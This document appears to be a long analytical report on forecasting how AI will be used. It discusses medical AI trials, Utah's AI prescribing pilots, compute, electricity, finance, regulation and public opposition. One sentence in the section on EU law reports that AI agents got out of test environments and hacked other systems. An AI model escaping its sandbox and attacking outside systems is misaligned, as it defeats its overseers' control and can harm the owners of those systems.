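The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% range 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the top of the range, 18% more, was just within that limit. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the data are also consistent with no reduction or a small increase.

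The other results were clearer. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results from the same trial, which showed 44% less reading work for radiologists. Its headline is wrong about interval cancers. At least one radiologist still read every scan, which is far from the replacement of radiologists that Hinton forecast in 2016.

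MASAI avoided the main weakness of Epic's early tests because it compared two complete ways of running a screening service. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and finding more cancers doesn't always save lives, since some cancers would never have caused harm. Almost five years passed between the first participant joining and the final result. A forecaster who expects health systems to wait for this kind of evidence should allow for a similar delay, during which developers may replace the AI system several times.

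### Why good test results may not carry over

A model that has learned real patterns can still do worse in a new hospital because the patients are different. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, 31% of its alerts will be correct. If only 2% do, 11% will be. Hospitals also record data and treat patients differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. With the second version, catching 60% of cases required a score threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another.

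False alarms also change how people respond to later alerts. A nurse who has just checked ten false alarms may reasonably take longer to respond to the eleventh alert. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which leaves staff with fewer alerts to check but could also hide a patient's decline.

The opposite danger is over-reliance. Staff who expect an alert for every case of sepsis may look less carefully at patients without one, and the new Epic model still misses many cases. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned that AI would cause students and trainees to lose skills, but only 28% worried about losing their own. The survey didn't measure actual loss of skill, but trainees who learn with AI from the start may never learn to spot its mistakes.

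The benefit can also depend on how staff organise their work. The AI in MASAI could save reading time because two radiologists read each scan in the standard procedure. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening scan, so the same AI couldn't save work that way, though it might still help find cancers.

Liability is another obstacle, because a doctor may be sued for following a wrong recommendation or for overriding a correct one. Doctors in the survey ranked clear liability rules first among regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI and willingness to adopt it. Evidence that a tool is safe and works was also important to 88% of them. Companies have less reason to provide that evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward FDA clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers may pay for a device without such proof.

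### Do general-purpose models shorten the lag?

Hospitals have traditionally needed separate AI products to read breast scans, predict sepsis and check for eye disease. A language model can help with many tasks as soon as a doctor opens it. Doctors are used to such tools, since 77% use AI at least once a week in their private lives.

The survey suggests that this has greatly shortened the time to first use, at least for finding information. The share of doctors who use AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in early 2026, while the share who use it to assist diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. The company behind OpenEvidence, a service that retrieves medical evidence and answers doctors' questions, reports that 40% of American doctors have adopted it, but that figure may include doctors who have tried it and don't use it regularly. At one health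 system, 1,075 trained users of ChatEHR, a program that summarises patient records, held 23,000 sessions in three months, an average of fewer than two a week each.

Decision-support systems may already be capable enough for much wider use. Stanford HAI reports that a Microsoft system running on OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors. But the doctors worked without their usual tools, and published cases are unusually neat. On another benchmark, leading language models made 12 to 15 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases, mostly because they left out something important, such as a critical test.

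The lag before good evidence arrives has not shortened in the same way. A January 2026 review of more than 500 clinical AI studies found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. General-purpose models are now often used before the evidence arrives, as Epic's first sepsis score was. FDA counts miss most of this change because, as of July 2025, none of the authorised AI devices used a large language model.

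Doctors expect AI-assisted diagnosis to spread quickly. Of those who considered it relevant to their practice, about 45% were already using it or expected to by the end of 2026. The next survey will help test whether these expectations predict use better than research trends do.

### Utah hands over some decisions

In decision support, a person makes the final choice, but Utah has begun to let AI make some of these choices. In January 2026, the state allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and after that about 10% are checked at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

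In April, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making this recommendation. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and took further action six months later.

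Since 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

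The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months. It exempts the company from certain rules and expressly does not endorse the technology.

During the first stage, this is ordinary decision support. From the 101st patient onward, the AI makes the decision, even if the software is the same. A change in the rules can therefore create a new kind of use without any new research or capability. Nobody could have predicted from paper counts that this use would start in Utah or with acne.

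The early reviews can catch common errors but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 such cases, the upper limit is 0.6%. That upper limit may be good enough for acne creams. For Doctronic's renewals, 250 cases without a serious error would leave a possible rate of 1.2%, and a random check of 10% would miss nine out of ten later errors. To tell whether the approach is safe for riskier drugs, the state will need to track patients' outcomes as well as sample prescriptions.

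### A comparison with programming

Programming has good data on both test results and use, and the lag between them has been much shorter than in medicine. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, reached 80.9% at the end of 2025, and by 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic may be a special case, but no hospital has changed its work nearly as fast.

A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out within minutes, when a test fails, and can undo the change. In breast screening, it can take two years to learn that a scan was wrongly read as clear. Tools with slow feedback can still be adopted quickly, as Epic's sepsis model was, but slow feedback lets a bad tool stay in use for years. The number of papers about a decision-support tool is probably less helpful for forecasting its use over the next few years than whether it comes with software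 people already have and how soon they would notice its mistakes.

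## Which conditions decide how AI will be used, and how can a forecast allow for them?

Companies need chips, electricity and money to run AI for large numbers of people, and laws and public opposition can restrict what they build and sell. Any of these conditions could change within five years, and forecasters can't infer most of them from research papers, so they usually make the forecast conditional on assumptions about them.

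### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast states how much people will use AI if a condition holds, and how much if it fails. The forecaster then estimates the chance P that it holds and combines the results:

expected use = P × (use if it holds) + (1 − P) × (use if it fails)

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what share of American employees will use AI daily at the end of 2028, and thinks it depends on whether computing capacity grows fast enough for AI companies to keep cutting prices. The forecaster expects 35% if it does and 22% if it doesn't, and puts the chance of that growth at 70%. (All three numbers are invented.) The combined forecast is 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 22, or about 31%. If bad news from lenders lowers the chance to 40%, the forecast falls to about 27%, and the forecaster doesn't have to rethink the other two numbers. It is best to publish all three numbers, because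 the true figure will probably be closer to 35% or 22% than to 31%.

A forecast that depends on several conditions should account for how they are linked. If three conditions each have an 80% chance and are independent, the chance that all three hold is 51%. If they always hold or fail together, it is 80%. Money, chips and electricity are closely linked, so multiplying their chances would probably underestimate the chance that all three conditions hold.

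Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers can't tell from a single probability how their choices would change the outcome. But a conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. For example, lenders might stop financing data centres because customers use AI less than expected. A forecaster could then correctly predict low use after a credit squeeze, but a government that restored credit might not raise use.

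### Scenarios and GATE

A scenario describes one coherent future, usually without giving it a probability. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also suggest deciding in advance which signs should lead planners to revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. Scenarios are good for working out how conditions affect one another, but each added detail makes a scenario less likely, even if it makes it more convincing.

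A scenario writer has to decide how quickly AI will spread, which experts disagree about. Some expect very capable systems to speed up their own adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Others expect regulation, liability, reorganisation and the need for physical infrastructure to slow adoption however capable the systems are.

Integrated models calculate the spread of AI from equations. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects three parts:

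1. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. Automation raises economic output, and some of that output goes back into AI.

In the basic version of the model, an imaginary planner who knows the future chooses the investments that maximise the present value of people's consumption. Adjustment costs make it expensive to build capacity quickly. The model covers only two extremes for displaced workers, in which they either all move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or leave the labour force for good. An optional extension makes investors unsure how much compute automation requires, which would tend to reduce investment.

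*GATE* therefore assumes that AI spreads roughly as fast as the economy can build the capacity to run it. The basic design has no separate delay for obstacles such as hospitals' concerns about liability or managers' slowness to reorganise departments. It also treats better methods as equally valuable at every scale of compute, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of different levels of investment than for predicting how many people will use AI in 2028.

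### Chips and data centres

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. A forecast for mid-2026 that extrapolated the 2023 rate from the start of 2024 would have been about nine times too high. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

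According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity. Computing capacity at the largest data centre has grown even faster than the flow of new chips. Epoch AI found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year.

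The largest computing sites matter most for training larger models. Someone forecasting AI use should pay more attention to total capacity for running models, which can be spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimates the world's capacity for running AI agents and forecasts that its growth will slow.

A shortage of a single component could break the trend. The International Energy Agency expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. If chips become scarce, AI companies can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or shift computing capacity from training to serving customers. The last option would maintain customers' access at first but slow the improvement of later models.

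### Electricity

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). This projection comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), so it is conditional on the policies that governments have announced.

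The IEA's projection hardly changed during 2026. In April, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected that data centres' electricity consumption would grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, and the report projected that it would triple over the next five years, an average of 25% a year.

That projection is hard to reconcile with the growth in chips. If new chips got 40% more calculation out of each unit of electricity every year, a figure chosen only for illustration, electricity growth of 25% would support 75% annual growth in computing capacity. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth would require energy efficiency to double every year. Unless efficiency improves that quickly, either the IEA's projection is too low or the growth in chips will slow well before 2030, and a forecaster who extrapolates both trends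 separately will be wrong about at least one of them.

The IEA's projection seems to allow for delays already. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running all year at full power, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026) attributes about three quarters of the projected increase, or roughly 380 terawatt-hours, to AI facilities. Some of the 50 gigawatts may already be in operation, and few sites run at full power all the time. Even so, the IEA evidently doesn't expect every planned site to be finished and busy by 2030. It says that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support.

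Some American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has begun at only about a fifth of these projects. To make the supply reliable, a developer also has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, and gas turbines are scarce.

A shortage of electricity is a bigger risk to forecasts of how much work people will hand over to agents than to forecasts of how many people will use a chatbot. The IEA reports that energy use per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, and simple text queries now use very little, so a shortage wouldn't necessarily limit the number of users. But some video, reasoning and agent tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. If efficiency improves tenfold while a user switches to tasks that need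 1,000 times as much energy, that user's consumption still rises 100-fold.

### Finance

AI companies increasingly rely on borrowed money. The IEA puts the capital spending of the largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or persuade investors to cover the difference.

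The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular if, for example, a chip supplier invests in an AI company that spends the money on the supplier's chips. The Bank warns that such connections make stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before. The Bank also estimates that these companies' debts and other commitments, some of which don't appear as debt in their accounts, exceed $4 trillion. It expects the financing needs of AI businesses to rise further in 2027.

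If investors lower their expectations of AI revenue, borrowing will become more expensive and companies will cancel or postpone data centres. Most of the effect on AI use will come a year or more later, because existing data centres will keep running. Use might rise for a while if struggling owners rent out their chips cheaply. A credit squeeze in 2027 should therefore change a forecast for 2029 more than a forecast for 2027.

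Heavy investment is also weaker evidence of future use than it seems. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also invest mainly because it fears a competitor will get ahead.

### Law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It could probably afford that, so losing access to the European market is the greater threat to the use of its models.

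Enforcement seems to be getting stricter. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the outcome may depend on how courts read the exemption.

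The United States relies more on voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These commitments alone are unlikely to reduce use much, but they could become the basis for binding rules. Strong AI legislation is much more likely after the Democrats' midterm victory, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), though it would still need President Trump's signature.

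Laws tend to change AI use suddenly rather than gradually. A ban or a delayed launch can stop the use of a product across a whole region at once, while clear liability rules could encourage cautious professionals, such as the doctors in the American Medical Association's survey, to start using AI. Forecasters should treat a major legal decision as a separate branch of the forecast rather than just widen the range around the trend.

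### Public consent

On 3 November 2026, American voters voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

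These votes tend to be held where opposition is already strong, so they don't reflect national opinion. Residents of a town that rejects a data centre can still use AI that runs in one elsewhere. A few dozen local defeats would mostly raise costs and push developers to build in other places. The trend could break if opposition spread to whole states or to the regions with the best grid connections.

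How data centres affect electricity bills depends partly on policy. The IEA argues that a large, steady customer can lower prices where there is spare generating capacity, but may raise them where the grid needs expensive upgrades. Regulators could remove one of the main reasons for opposing data centres by making the centres pay for those upgrades.

### Why is use so far behind capability?

The best models can finish some software tasks that take a person a work week, but most businesses still don't use AI. Three surveys from 2026 measure different aspects of use:

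- A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is rising gradually and exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms.
- In the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, as Gallup reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026).
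- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share had not grown.

The first two figures are compatible because a large firm employs many people but counts only once in a survey of businesses, and because employees can use AI without their employer's involvement. The third is the most surprising, since models improved greatly while the share of companies reporting an effect on profit stayed flat.

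One explanation is that use lags capability, as it did with electricity. Companies first have to train staff, reorganise work and connect the new tools to their old systems. This work comes before the benefits, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. On this view, we would expect the flat share in McKinsey's survey early in the process.

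The other explanation is that tests overstate how useful AI is in ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR had experienced software developers work with and without AI tools from early 2025. The developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. In another experiment, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work than colleagues without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but substantially worse work on a task beyond those abilities. Companies may struggle to profit from AI tools if staff can't tell when the tools help.

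Both experiments used far out-of-date models, so they don't show that today's models slow people down. They are better evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which makes surveys that ask about time saved unreliable. Customers do seem to find AI useful. The IEA reports that over about a year, major AI providers' active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold, so revenue per user grew by about two thirds. Some of that growth may come from higher prices or from companies still experimenting, but customers seldom keep paying more for something that doesn't help.

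Sarma and colleagues doubt that ordinary adoption figures can settle the matter, since slow gains fit both explanations. More specific observations could help:

- If a company keeps using the same model for two years and its gains keep growing as it reorganises, the delay was in the company. If the gains stay near zero, the model was probably less useful than its scores suggested.
- Randomised trials can measure finished work in real jobs instead of asking people how much time they saved. Large gains for individual workers alongside flat company profits would support the lag explanation.
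- Early adopters should pull ahead of similar companies that started later if reorganisation is the main obstacle. They should give up on the tools more often if the tools disappoint.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but Hong's results at Epoch AI suggest that tests are most likely to overstate AI's usefulness for work that requires judgement.

If the lag explains most of the gap, use will keep rising for years even if capability stops improving, because companies have not yet made full use of the models they already have. If tests overstate usefulness, use will rise mainly when models get better at real work. A forecaster can assign a probability to each possibility and update it as new trials appear.

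### Which conditions leave early signs in research?

Research results can show changes in cost, reliability and safety before they affect use. Papers and technical reports describe methods that reduce the compute needed for a task, often before those savings reach customers. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $20 today will cost 20 cents in two years, and many more companies could easily justify paying for it. Researchers should therefore report the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts, not just the price of running the model.

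Forecasters can estimate a model's reliability from repeated tests. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but extending METR's curve to 99% gives about 20 seconds. The curve isn't accurate at that extreme, but it shows why a model with a long time horizon at 50% may be unsuitable for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. A rapid rise in success rates on short, routine tasks would be a better sign of wider use than another record on long ones.

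Safety evaluations can show that a company is likely to restrict a model. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity. If published scores are approaching such a threshold, the company may release its next model late or with limits on what it will do.

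Elections, court rulings and credit conditions barely show up in AI research, so forecasters have to estimate the chances of different outcomes from polls, court schedules and bond prices. They also have to update these estimates much more often than they would a yearly count of publications. In the week before the Bank of England's warning, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though they have since regained part of it. A swing like that is a good reason to reconsider the chance of a credit squeeze, but it is little help in estimating how much people would use AI if the squeeze came.
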